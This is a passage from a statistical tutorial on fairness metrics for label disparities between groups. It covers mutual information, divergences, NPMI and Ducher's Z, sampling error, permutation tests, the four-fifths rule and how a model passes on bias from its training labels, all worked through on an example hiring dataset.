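Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same label, and highest if all labels are equally common. It is measured in nats when using natural logarithms and in bits when using logarithms to base 2. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The labels in the hiring data have an entropy of 1.079 nats, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three labels. The entropy is 1.055 within groups A and B and 0.950 within C, and the average weighted by group size is 1.044. Learning an applicant's group therefore removes 1.079 − 1.044 = 0.035 nats of uncertainty, about 3 per cent of the total.

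A second formula gives the same number directly from the shares:

I = Σ P(y, g) ln [ P(y | g) / P(y) ]

Grouping the terms of this sum by group shows that mutual information is the average, weighted by group size, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each group's label distribution and the overall one. This divergence measures how badly the overall shares predict the group's labels. It is 0.017 for group A, 0.059 for B and 0.068 for C. When the gaps are small, mutual information is close to half of χ²/n. For the hiring data, mutual information is 0.0348 and half of χ²/n is 0.0354. Mutual information therefore weights gaps in much the same way as chi-squared, including giving extra weight to rare labels.

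Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, introduced mutual information as a fairness measure called the prejudice index. They use "prejudice" for any statistical dependence on a sensitive attribute. Prejudice is direct when a model uses the attribute itself, and indirect when the outputs depend on the attribute by any route. The prejudice index measures indirect prejudice, which is the failure of independence that Definition 2.1 describes. They added the index as a penalty when training a logistic regression, much as Aghaei and colleagues later did with an index for decision trees.

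They also define a normalised version:

NPI = I / √[ H(Y) × H(G) ]

Here H(G) is the entropy of the groups, 0.898 nats in the hiring data. Dividing the index by H(Y) gives 0.032, the proportion of uncertainty about the label that the group removes. Dividing by H(G) gives 0.039, the proportion of uncertainty about the group that the label removes. Statisticians call each of these proportions Theil's U. The normalised prejudice index is their geometric mean, 0.035, and lies between 0 and 1. It matches the raw index here only by coincidence.

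Several authors use the name "normalised mutual information" but normalise differently. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, divide by the joint entropy of group and label, which gives 0.018 for the hiring data, about half the other value. Readers who compare published figures therefore need to check the denominator. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the prejudice index to many groups, many labels and several notions of fairness. They warn that raw mutual information is not generally comparable from one notion to another, and suggest dividing by the entropy of the outcome.

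Mutual information can be small even when the disparity is serious. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, calculates that moving from an even split to 45–55 changes it by only about 0.007 bits. It therefore recommends using bits to compare models, not to judge a single stereotype. Žliobaitė found the same effect in her tests on artificial data and advised against using mutual information to measure discrimination. In a balanced dataset with 50 per cent discrimination by her definition, the groups' rates are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the rate difference and V are both 0.50, but the normalised mutual information is 0.19. She also objected that mutual information has no sign, so it cannot show which group is worse off, and that it depends on the balance of groups and labels. Like the plain rate difference, it missed nearly total discrimination when nine-tenths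 of the people were protected and nine-tenths of the labels favourable. V also depends on the balance of groups and labels, and it is only 0.11 in that extreme case.

### Divergences between two groups

Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, compare two groups directly, without reference to the overall shares. They measure disparate impact as the divergence between the two groups' output distributions. A divergence is 0 when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The total variation distance is one, and the KL divergence, Σ P(y | g) ln [P(y | g) / P(y | h)] for groups g and h, is another. These are the values for the three pairs of groups in the hiring data:

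| Pair | Total variation | KL, first from second | KL, second from first | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.027 |

The three pairs are equally far apart in total variation. The KL divergence is largest between A and B because it depends on the ratios between shares. A's office share is twice B's, and B's warehouse share is twice A's. Between A and C, the office share differs by a factor of two but the rejection share by a factor of only 1.5.

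Wang and colleagues chose the KL divergence for its connection with hypothesis testing. Suppose an observer sees k labels, all from one group, and has to decide whether the group is A or B. The observer can make the chance of one kind of mistake shrink roughly like e^(−0.139k) as k grows. When the divergence is larger, the observer needs fewer labels to tell which group they came from.

Wang and colleagues applied it to predictions of whether people in a Florida county would be arrested within two years of leaving prison. The data covered 5,278 people, and the average predicted probability was 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for white people. Binary outputs with these probabilities have a total variation distance of 0.105 and a KL divergence of about 0.022 nats. They then calculated which small changes to African Americans' recorded characteristics would bring the outputs closer together.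 Changing the number of earlier offences made a clear difference, but changing the length of stay in prison made hardly any.

The KL divergence of A from C would be infinite if group C had received no office jobs. Kamishima and colleagues decided against using it in another of their indices for this reason. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by taking the mean of the two groups' KL divergences from their average distribution, so it never exceeds about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

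*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) averages such comparisons over every pair of groups to study photographs labelled by emotion. Its formulas also divide by the number of labels. Its "Wasserstein distance" is therefore the average absolute gap between two groups' shares of a label, which is 0.13 for the hiring data. The paper gives the range of this measure as 0 to 1, but with seven emotions it cannot exceed 2/7, or 0.29, so a score of a few per cent indicates a larger disparity than the stated range suggests.

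Another approach compares the mix of groups among people who carry a label with the mix among everyone else. *Biased Heritage* (2025) does this for each emotion label. It uses a measure of overlap that Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, borrowed from ecology, where it compares the species found at two sites. One minus the overlap is the total variation distance. In the hiring data, the distance is 0.22 for both office and warehouse jobs and 0.07 for rejections, and the average is 0.17. This average gives every label the same weight, as the DIDI does for groups.

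### Scores for single pairs of group and label

An overall index does not show where a disparity lies. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues needed something more specific in their 2022 study of AffectNet, a collection of about 290,000 face photographs. Men and women appeared almost equally often, but one sex made up 72 per cent of the faces labelled angry. The impact ratio was of no use because no emotion is a favourable outcome and no group is the obvious reference. They turned to normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which linguists had used to find words that occur together unusually often:

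NPMI(g, y) = ln [ P(g, y) / (P(g) P(y)) ] / −ln P(g, y)

The numerator of normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count of a group-label pair to the count expected if group and label were independent. NPMI is 1 when the group and label occur only together, 0 when the actual count equals the expected one, and −1 when they never occur together.

Ducher's Z, a measure from biology, asks how far the count has moved from the expected one towards the most extreme value that the totals allow. It also runs from −1 to 1. Both scores for the hiring data are below, with the actual count as a multiple of the expected count:

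| Group and label | Actual / expected | NPMI | Ducher's Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, office | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A, warehouse | 0.77 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| A, no offer | 0.95 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| B, office | 0.63 | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| B, warehouse | 1.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| B, no offer | 0.95 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| C, office | 0.63 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| C, warehouse | 0.77 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| C, no offer | 1.43 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

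Groups B and C both received 37.5 per cent fewer office jobs than expected. They have the same Z, but the NPMI for C and office jobs is closer to zero because C is smaller and the pair is rarer. The most over-represented pair is B in the warehouse by NPMI, but A in the office by Z.

For an over-represented pair, Z equals Žliobaitė's normalised difference between the group and everyone else, so A's score for office jobs is 0.375 before rounding. For an under-represented pair, the formula uses the limit in the other direction, so −1 is the opposite extreme.

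NPMI drops sharply when a pair goes from nearly absent to absent. If one person in group C had an office job, C's NPMI for office jobs would be −0.50, and if nobody did, it would be −1. Z would move only from −0.97 to −1. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found this in real data in their later study of twenty datasets. In one dataset, no faces labelled disgusted and very few labelled afraid belonged to people over 70. NPMI was −1 for the first pair and −0.22 for the second, while Z was −1 and −0.9. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the researchers recommended Z because its values are easier to interpret.

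### Two datasets that the DIDI and V rank differently

Suppose that the same numbers of people from each group apply to the company the following year, and that it makes the same numbers of offers. It now treats group C exactly like the average applicant, but sorts A and B into different jobs more sharply:

| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 252 | 96 | 252 | 600 |
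| B | 36 | 138 | 126 | 300 |
| C | 32 | 26 | 42 | 100 |
| All | 320 | 260 | 420 | 1,000 |

Every group's rejection rate is 0.42. The indices for the two years are:

| Index | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| DIDI | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| DIDI weighted by group size | 0.216 | 0.240 |
| Cramér's V | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.035 | 0.065 |

The company improved by the DIDI but got worse by V. Group C's contribution to the DIDI fell from 0.36 in the first year to zero in the second, which outweighs the rise from 0.44 to 0.60 in A and B. V gives C little weight because C is a tenth of the applicants, so V rises because of the wider gap between the two large groups. Weighting the DIDI by group size is enough to make it rise too. Squaring the gaps then widens the difference between the years, because the second year's disparity is concentrated in a few large gaps.

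Both rankings are valid. The second year is better for an auditor who wants no group, however small, to stand out, and worse for one who wants to know how strongly an applicant's group predicts the job offered. If the auditor cares mainly about who gets rejected, the second year is clearly better, and the weighted indices are misleading.

### Agreement on facial-expression datasets

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice. They started with 55 collections of face images and kept 20, ranging from about two hundred photographs to nearly 300,000. Few recorded people's age, sex or race, so they used a model to estimate them. They reviewed 17 metrics. Ten measure the mix of groups regardless of labels, five measure the overall association between group and label, and two score single pairs of a group and a label.

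The five association metrics were V, T, Pearson's coefficient, Theil's U and normalised mutual information, with U calculated in both directions. For each of the three attributes, the researchers ranked the datasets by each metric and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The lowest correlation between any two metrics, averaged over the attributes, was 0.91, between the two directions of U. Since the rankings hardly differed, the researchers recommended V because it is easier to read. V has published cut-offs, can reach 1 when the numbers of groups and labels differ, and spreads its values over more of the range, whereas U and normalised mutual information were very low for every dataset. *Biased Heritage* later used V for the same task.

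There are several reasons to expect this much agreement. V, T and Pearson's coefficient are all calculated from χ²/n, so they must rank datasets identically when the tables have the same shape. Mutual information is close to half of χ²/n when gaps are small, and the associations in these datasets were only weak or medium as measured by V. The study also used the same few emotions and the same groups throughout. All five metrics give larger groups more weight. The DIDI, which was not among them, could have ranked the datasets differently, as the two hiring years show.

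Two invented datasets from Hosseini and colleagues show that these measures can disagree outside such conditions. Each has two labels and two groups, which make up 5 and 95 per cent of the people. In the first, everyone in the small group has the same label and the large group is split evenly between the labels. In the second, everyone in the large group has the same label and the small group is split evenly. The normalised prejudice index is 0.09 for the first and 0.54 for the second. By the formulas above, V is 0.22 and 0.70, while the DIDI is 1.00 for both.

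The change comes from the rarity of one label. The labels are almost evenly split in the first dataset, but only 2.5 per cent of people in the second have the less common one. Each group's gap from the overall shares is the same in both datasets, but it contributes far more to the measure when one label is rare. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the change to weighting by group size, but the group sizes are also the same in both datasets.

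Their alternative, the Conditional-Entropy Bias Index, takes the proportion by which each group's entropy falls below the overall entropy, replaces negative values with zero, and averages over groups without weighting. It is 0.50 for both datasets. In the second dataset, the score comes entirely from the large group, whose label distribution is close to the overall one. The small group, whose distribution is unusual, scores zero because its labels are more varied than average. The index can therefore fail to reflect a minority group's difference even though it weights all groups equally.

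The metrics are likely to agree when disparities are mild, groups are not tiny, labels are not rare and the tables have the same shape. Hiring data can easily fail these conditions because it often has small minority groups and rare outcomes.

### Maximal correlation and measures in software

Maximal correlation, also known as HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, is the coefficient that Giuliani and Lombardi approximated with polynomials. For categories, it is the strongest correlation possible when each group and each label is given a numerical score. For the hiring data it is 0.24. The scores that produce this value put A and B at opposite ends of one scale, with C in between, and office and warehouse jobs at opposite ends of the other, with rejection in between. Maximal correlation measures only the strongest pattern in the table, so here it leaves out most of C's high rejection rate,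 while V combines all the patterns. With two groups or two labels there is only one pattern, and the two measures are equal.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking datasets and models for bias, offers several of these measures as pre-training metrics, which apply to the data before a model is trained. They include the difference in label proportions, the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences, the total variation distance and the largest gap in the proportion of any one label. Each compares two groups at a time.

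The table below matches each index to the question it answers, with its value for the first year's hiring data:

| Index | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| DIDI | 0.80 | How far are the groups' shares from the overall shares in total, if every group counts equally? |
| Chi-squared | 70.9 | How far are the counts from independence, given the size of the dataset? |
| Cramér's V | 0.19 | How strong is the association on a scale from 0 to 1? |
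| Mutual information | 0.035 nats | How much does knowing a person's group reduce uncertainty about the label? |
| Normalised prejudice index | 0.035 | How large is that reduction relative to the uncertainty about group and label? |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, A and B | 0.034 nats | How different are the outcomes of two particular groups? |
| Ducher's Z, C and no offer | 0.31 | How over- or under-represented is one group in one label? |
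| Maximal correlation | 0.24 | How strong is the strongest single pattern? |

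## Sampling error and small groups

The DIDI of 0.80 is exact for the company's 1,000 applicants, but it is only an estimate of how the hiring process treats the three groups. The same process would have produced different counts with different applicants, and chance alone would leave some gaps between the groups' shares, as with the lottery.

The DIDI adds up the sizes of these chance gaps, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. If group C gets three office jobs too many in one draw and three too few in the next, the gap adds 0.03 to the index both times. The index is therefore above zero by chance even when group and label are independent, and an analyst needs to know how large it would be by chance alone.

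### The chance level of the DIDI

If labels had nothing to do with groups, the 100 applicants in group C would be like a random draw from the 1,000. Their share of office jobs would vary around the overall share, 0.32. For a random draw of n_g people from a pool of n, the standard deviation of a label's share is

√[ p(1 − p)(1/n_g − 1/n) ]

where p is the label's share in the whole pool. The term 1/n appears because the group is part of the pool, so a group that contained everybody could not differ from it. For group C and office jobs, the standard deviation is √(0.32 × 0.68 × 0.009) = 0.044.

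Such gaps roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 of its standard deviation. (The exact factor is √(2/π).) Group C's gap in office jobs would therefore average 0.035 by chance. Adding up all nine pairs gives

chance level of DIDI ≈ 0.8 × Σ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_g − 1/n) ]

For the hiring data this is about 0.19, of which group A contributes 0.03, B 0.05 and C 0.11. The measured 0.80 is more than four times as high. But if only 100 people had applied, in the same proportions, the DIDI would still be 0.80 and its chance level would be about 0.60. The other indices have chance levels too:

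| Index | Measured | By chance, 1,000 applicants | By chance, 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIDI | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| DIDI weighted by group size | 0.216 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cramér's V | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The formula is unreliable for very small groups because their shares can take only a few values. A group of one, like the lone applicant in group D, adds about 1.3 to the DIDI on average even if the company treats that person like everyone else. A dataset with many tiny groups can therefore have a very high DIDI without any real disparity.

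### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test compares the measured index with its chance level without assuming a normal distribution. For the hiring data, it works like this:

1. Calculate the DIDI of the real table, which is 0.80.
2. List every applicant's group in one column and label in another, then put the labels in random order. The group sizes and the numbers of offers stay the same, but any link between group and label disappears.
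3. Calculate the DIDI of the shuffled table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffled tables whose DIDI is at least 0.80, add 1 for the real table, and divide by 10,000.

The result is the p-value, the probability of an index at least this high if group and label were independent. The average of the shuffled values also estimates the chance level better than the formula does. With 1,000 applicants, the probability that a shuffled table reaches 0.80 is less than one in ten million. With 100 applicants, more than one shuffled table in ten would reach it, so the same label shares would be weak evidence of a disparity.

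*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) applies the method to two groups and any measure of a model's fairness. Its algorithm often has to divide each value of the measure, from real or shuffled data, by its estimated standard error. This is needed because shuffling tests whether the groups are alike in every way that affects the measure, and two groups can have equal error rates but differ in other ways. The DIDI does not need this adjustment for testing whether group and label are independent, because shuffling tests that directly.

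The chi-squared test is an older shortcut. If group and label are independent, the chi-squared statistic averages (number of groups − 1) × (number of labels − 1), which is 4 for the hiring data, and exceeds 9.49 only 5 per cent of the time. The actual value is 70.9. With 100 applicants in the same proportions, it would be 7.1, for a p-value of 0.13. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each cell for this test, but group C's would be 3.2, 2.6 and 4.2, so shuffling is safer for a sample that small.

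### Upward bias with many groups

Chance also inflates an index when a real disparity exists. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show this in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* for measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. One of these, closely related to the DIDI, is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the groups' rates and their mean. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. Random error sometimes pushes a group's rate across the mean, and taking the absolute value then turns the overshoot into extra disparity.

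In a simulation of 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six disparity measures were too high on average. The error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A model that performs equally well for everyone would therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups.

The bias is easiest to correct in the variance between groups. The variance of the measured rates is, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so subtracting an estimate of the second term removes the bias. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance is 0, but the measured variance averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points.

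Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Resampling adds a second layer of random error to the one already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the usual amount from each bootstrap value. In simulations with 100 groups, they counted how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true variance:

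| Group sizes and true performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity by race and by age in a model's true positive rate (the share of actual high earners it identified), but the corrected intervals included zero. The oldest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1 per cent of the test data.

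The DIDI has no equally simple correction, because the bias of an absolute gap depends on the true gap. The bias is largest when the true gap is zero and almost disappears when the gap is several standard errors wide. If the shares in the hiring data were the true ones, the DIDI of a new sample of 1,000 applicants would be only about 0.01 too high on average. Subtracting the full chance level of 0.19 from 0.80 would therefore remove much of the real disparity, so the chance level should be used as a benchmark for a test and not as a correction.

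### A confidence interval for the impact ratio

For two outcomes, an analyst can put an interval around the impact ratio directly. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, derive one with the delta method, which treats a ratio as a straight-line function of its ingredients when the random errors are small. With r for the ratio, q and p for the rates of the comparison and reference groups, and n_q and n_p for their sizes, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

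r ± 1.96 × r × √[ (1 − q) / (q × n_q) + (1 − p) / (p × n_p) ]

For offers of any kind, group C's ratio against A is 0.67, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.83. The interval excludes 1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But it includes 0.8, so the underlying ratio could be above or below the four-fifths threshold. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would run from 0.14 to 1.19.

When favourable outcomes are rare, each term under the square root is close to 1 divided by the number of favourable outcomes in that group. The precision of the ratio then depends on these numbers, so the ratio is unreliable if a group has only four favourable outcomes, even if the group is large.

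Besse and colleagues found a borderline case in the German Credit data, 1,000 records of loan applicants that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The impact ratio by national origin was 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87. An auditor's conclusion therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Besse and colleagues assume disparate impact and reject that assumption only if the data show that the ratio is above the threshold, which these data do not. A test that started from the opposite assumption would not reject it either, because the interval includes 0.8.

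### Two standard deviations and four-fifths

US courts have often asked instead whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the shortage of Mexican Americans on grand juries in a Texas county, the Supreme Court noted that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that selection was random. It applied the same reasoning to hiring that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. For two groups, the number of standard deviations is

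z = (p − q) / √[ P(1 − P)(1/n_p + 1/n_q) ]

where P is the selection rate of both groups together. If the groups have equal chances, z falls outside ±2 about 5 per cent of the time. Its square is the chi-squared statistic for the same table.

*Hazelwood* also shows how much the result depends on the reference pool. The suburban St Louis district had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them black. With the city's qualified teachers included, 15.4 per cent of the pool was black, and the shortfall was about 6.5 standard deviations. Without them, the figures were 5.7 per cent and about 1.7 standard deviations.

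The four-fifths rule depends only on the ratio of the rates, while z also depends on the number of people, so the two can contradict each other. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.60, well below the threshold, but z is only 0.9, and selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80. Now suppose a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.96, which passes, but z is 2.8.

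Small samples often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. An employer who decided on 25 men and 25 women by tossing a coin for each would select one sex at less than four-fifths of the other's rate about 40 per cent of the time. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the rule a crude test that flags some practices needlessly and misses others that deserve scrutiny. They consider some other parity tests statistically sounder but still limited for identifying disparate impact after the fact. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object more broadly that computer scientists have turned one part of the legal doctrine into a general-purpose metric.

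A significance test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss large disparities in small groups. If the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 0.80, each group needs about 190 people before the gap reaches two standard deviations. If the rates are 5 and 4 per cent, each group needs about 3,300. A minimum group size expressed as a share of the data, like New York's 2 per cent, does not solve this, because it is 20 people in an audit of 1,000 and 2,000 in an audit of 100,000.

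### Thresholds in recent audits

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Wilson, Kang and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked résumés that differed only in the candidates' names. For one model, they compared white men with black men among the top 50 candidates for each job. The impact ratio averaged 0.763, ranged from 0.042 to 1, and was below 0.8 in 55.41 per cent of the hiring scenarios. They then replaced 0.8 with a threshold based on statistical significance. They identified 20 to 30 as the smallest significant split, which gives a threshold of 0.666, and only 20.72 per cent of the scenarios fell below it.

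The smallest significant split also depends on the size of the groups. If each group has 50 candidates, a 20 to 30 split of 50 places is just significant, since chi-squared is 4.0 and the cut-off is 3.84. If the two groups are much larger, the smallest significant split of the 50 places is 18 to 32, a ratio of 0.56.

A screener that chose 50 names at random from two groups of 50 would produce a ratio below 0.8 in about 32 per cent of scenarios, and in about 48 per cent if it chose them from much larger groups. The 55 per cent figure therefore includes many gaps that a screener with no racial preference would have produced.

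Wilson and colleagues also reviewed earlier fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 gave their results as single numbers, without any estimate of variability.

A study of legal documents shows how a small group can affect the ratio. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights each of 1,000 judgments concerned. They had no data on the applicants' sex, so they compared the 931 judgments containing at least one gendered word, such as "she" or "father", with the 69 containing none. These groups do not correspond to women and men.

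El Kacemi and colleagues then retrained the model with a method meant to weaken stereotypes. The average impact ratio for the gender groups rose from 2.44 to 3.56, which would normally suggest a much larger disparity, but the average rate difference rose only from 0.149 to 0.156. The ratio's standard deviation across five training runs also rose, from 0.35 to 0.73. The ratio's denominator was calculated from the 69 documents, so a few predictions more or less could change the ratio substantially. They therefore reported the ratio only as a diagnostic and based their conclusions on the rate difference and error rates.

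They also kept only the articles that applied to more than 37 of the 1,000 documents, which left seven of the ten. This minimum applies to the whole test set, not to each group, so an article can meet it and still have very few documents in the smaller group. The article on the right to life applied to 56 documents, and only about four of them would be in the smaller group if they were spread in proportion to group size.

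### Many intersecting subgroups

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines the "resolution limit" as the point at which the uncertainty of a gap exceeds the gap itself. Its hardest test on the Adult data used about 228 subgroups with an average of 20 training records each. The subgroups came from race, sex, age band and whether the person was born in the United States, alone and in every combination.

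Testing 228 subgroups at the usual 5 per cent level would flag about 11 by chance even if there were no disparities. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of 0.05 × i / m. It then flags every subgroup up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups to 5 per cent.

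The tests also have to work for very small groups. The usual test, the Wald test, divides a gap by its estimated standard error. If all three members of a subgroup get a favourable decision, the estimated standard error of their rate is zero, even though three people are too few to determine the rate exactly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses the Wald test for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones. The Bayesian test starts from a broad range of possible rates, updates it with the observed counts, and draws many plausible values from the result. If every rate is equally likely at the start, three favourable decisions out of three give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.40 to 0.99.

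*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns these intervals into a score called the significant excess. The score is zero if the interval for a subgroup's gap includes zero, and otherwise it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. In the hiring data, group C's offer rate is 0.20 below everyone else's, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.30, so the significant excess is 0.10. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would include zero, so the score would be zero.

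The number of statistically significant disparities varies greatly between datasets. When a model was trained without any fairness rule and the gaps in its true positive rate were tested with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, an average of 27.3 of 35 subgroups had a significant gap on a dataset about reoffending, compared with 0.3 of 31 on the German Credit data. A model trained to shrink all the gaps in the German data, without a significance threshold, had a prediction error (log loss) of about 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving everyone a 50 per cent chance. The error was about 0.53 when the training method ignored gaps that chance could explain.

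However, a subgroup that passes such a test may still be at a disadvantage. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small subgroup can go uncertified, in which case its training method does nothing to reduce it. People in the smallest combinations of groups are the most exposed to this. Collecting more records of them would help, whereas changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

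### Labels in one dataset, groups in another

Some datasets have no group column, often because privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that has data on its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. Neither source shows how savings and ethnicity are related, so many joint distributions fit both. The researchers calculate the impact ratio for each one and report the lowest and highest values.

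The hiring company can illustrate the logic. Suppose it records only diplomas and job offers, and a survey of the same applicants supplies the number of diplomas in each group, as in the earlier example:

| | Group A | Groups B and C | Office jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma | 450 | 100 | 275 |
| No diploma | 150 | 300 | 45 |

Groups B and C have 100 diploma holders, so they could hold between 0 and 100 of the 275 office jobs that went to people with diplomas. They could also hold any number of the 45 that went to people without diplomas. Their total is therefore between 0 and 145, and their impact ratio against group A is between 0 and 1.24. The true ratio is 0.50, but the separate datasets are also consistent with equal rates, a ratio of 1.

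An analyst can get a single figure by assuming that, among people with the same diploma status, group makes no difference to the chance of an office job. This gives exactly 0.50 here, but only because the example was built that way. The assumption rules out disparate treatment, so it can hide discrimination an auditor may be looking for. On the Adult data, an estimate based on a similar assumption differed from the true ratio by 0.047, and one that assumed a hidden variable behind all the others differed by 0.162.

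Ramineni and colleagues tested the bounds in 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables. The bounds contained the true ratio every time, but they were 1.83 apart on average, which is often too wide to be informative. They can still be enough for a particular decision. In a simplified version of the Adult data, every possible value of the ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could tell that the ratio failed the four-fifths rule without seeing any complete records. The bounds are calculated as if the figures in both datasets were exact, so accounting for sampling error would widen them.

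## What a disparity in the labels means for a model trained on them

Suppose the hiring company trains a model on its 1,000 records and uses it to decide on later applicants. An auditor can apply the same indices to the labels in the records and to the model's outputs, but the values can differ widely. The model can reproduce, reduce or exaggerate the disparity in its training labels, and it can have disparate impact even if the labels have none. How the disparity changes depends on how often the model makes each kind of mistake in each group.

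### Equal error rates

The simplest case is Proposition 2.1 of Aghaei and colleagues. Write y for a person's label, ŷ for the model's output and g for the person's group. The proposition assumes that the labels have no disparate impact,

P(y | g) = P(y),

and that the model has equal error rates:

P(ŷ | y, g) = P(ŷ | y).

The proof that the outputs then have no disparate impact either takes one line. People who receive output ŷ in group g come from each of the possible labels, so

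P(ŷ | g) = Σ P(ŷ | y, g) × P(y | g),

where the sum runs over the labels. Equal error rates allow P(ŷ | y) to replace the first factor, and labels without disparate impact allow P(y) to replace the second. The sum is then Σ P(ŷ | y) × P(y), which is P(ŷ).

For example, suppose half the people in every group have a favourable label. In each group, the model gives a favourable output to 80 per cent of them (its true positive rate) and to 10 per cent of everyone else (its false positive rate). Every group's rate of favourable outputs is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

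Now suppose the labels do differ, with favourable rates of 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in another, and the model makes the same mistakes as before. The output rates are 0.45 and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The gap was 0.20 in the labels and is 0.14 in the outputs, so the model passes on 0.7 of it. With two labels and equal error rates, this fraction is always the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

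output gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × label gap

If a model has equal error rates across groups and predicts perfectly, it reproduces the whole gap in the labels. A model with equal error rates removes the gap only if it gives favourable outputs equally often to people with favourable and unfavourable labels, which makes it useless as a predictor. Equal error rates therefore do not by themselves correct a disparity in the labels, and Aghaei and colleagues warn that a model that meets only this condition may still have disparate impact if the data are discriminatory.

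If a model's error rates are equal across groups, the DIDI of its outputs is at most the DIDI of the labels, however many groups and labels there are. Let d(y) = P(y | g) − P(y) be group g's gap in label y. With equal error rates, the group's gap in output ŷ is Σ P(ŷ | y) × d(y), summed over the labels, and its absolute value is at most Σ P(ŷ | y) × |d(y)|. For each label y, the probabilities P(ŷ | y) add up to 1 over all the outputs, so summing this bound over the outputs gives Σ |d(y)|, the group's contribution to the DIDI of the labels. The general result is called the data processing inequality, and it also holds for mutual information.

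The labels in the hiring data have a DIDI of 0.80. If a model gets each label right 80 per cent of the time in every group and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two labels, every gap shrinks to 0.7 of its size and the DIDI of the outputs is 0.56. If its only error is to predict office jobs for applicants labelled with warehouse jobs, the DIDI is 0.44, the same as when an analyst merges the two labels. A model that always swaps office and warehouse jobs is wrong about 58 per cent of the applicants, but its outputs still have a DIDI of 0.80 because the swap moves the gaps from one label to the other without shrinking them.

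### Unequal error rates and amplification

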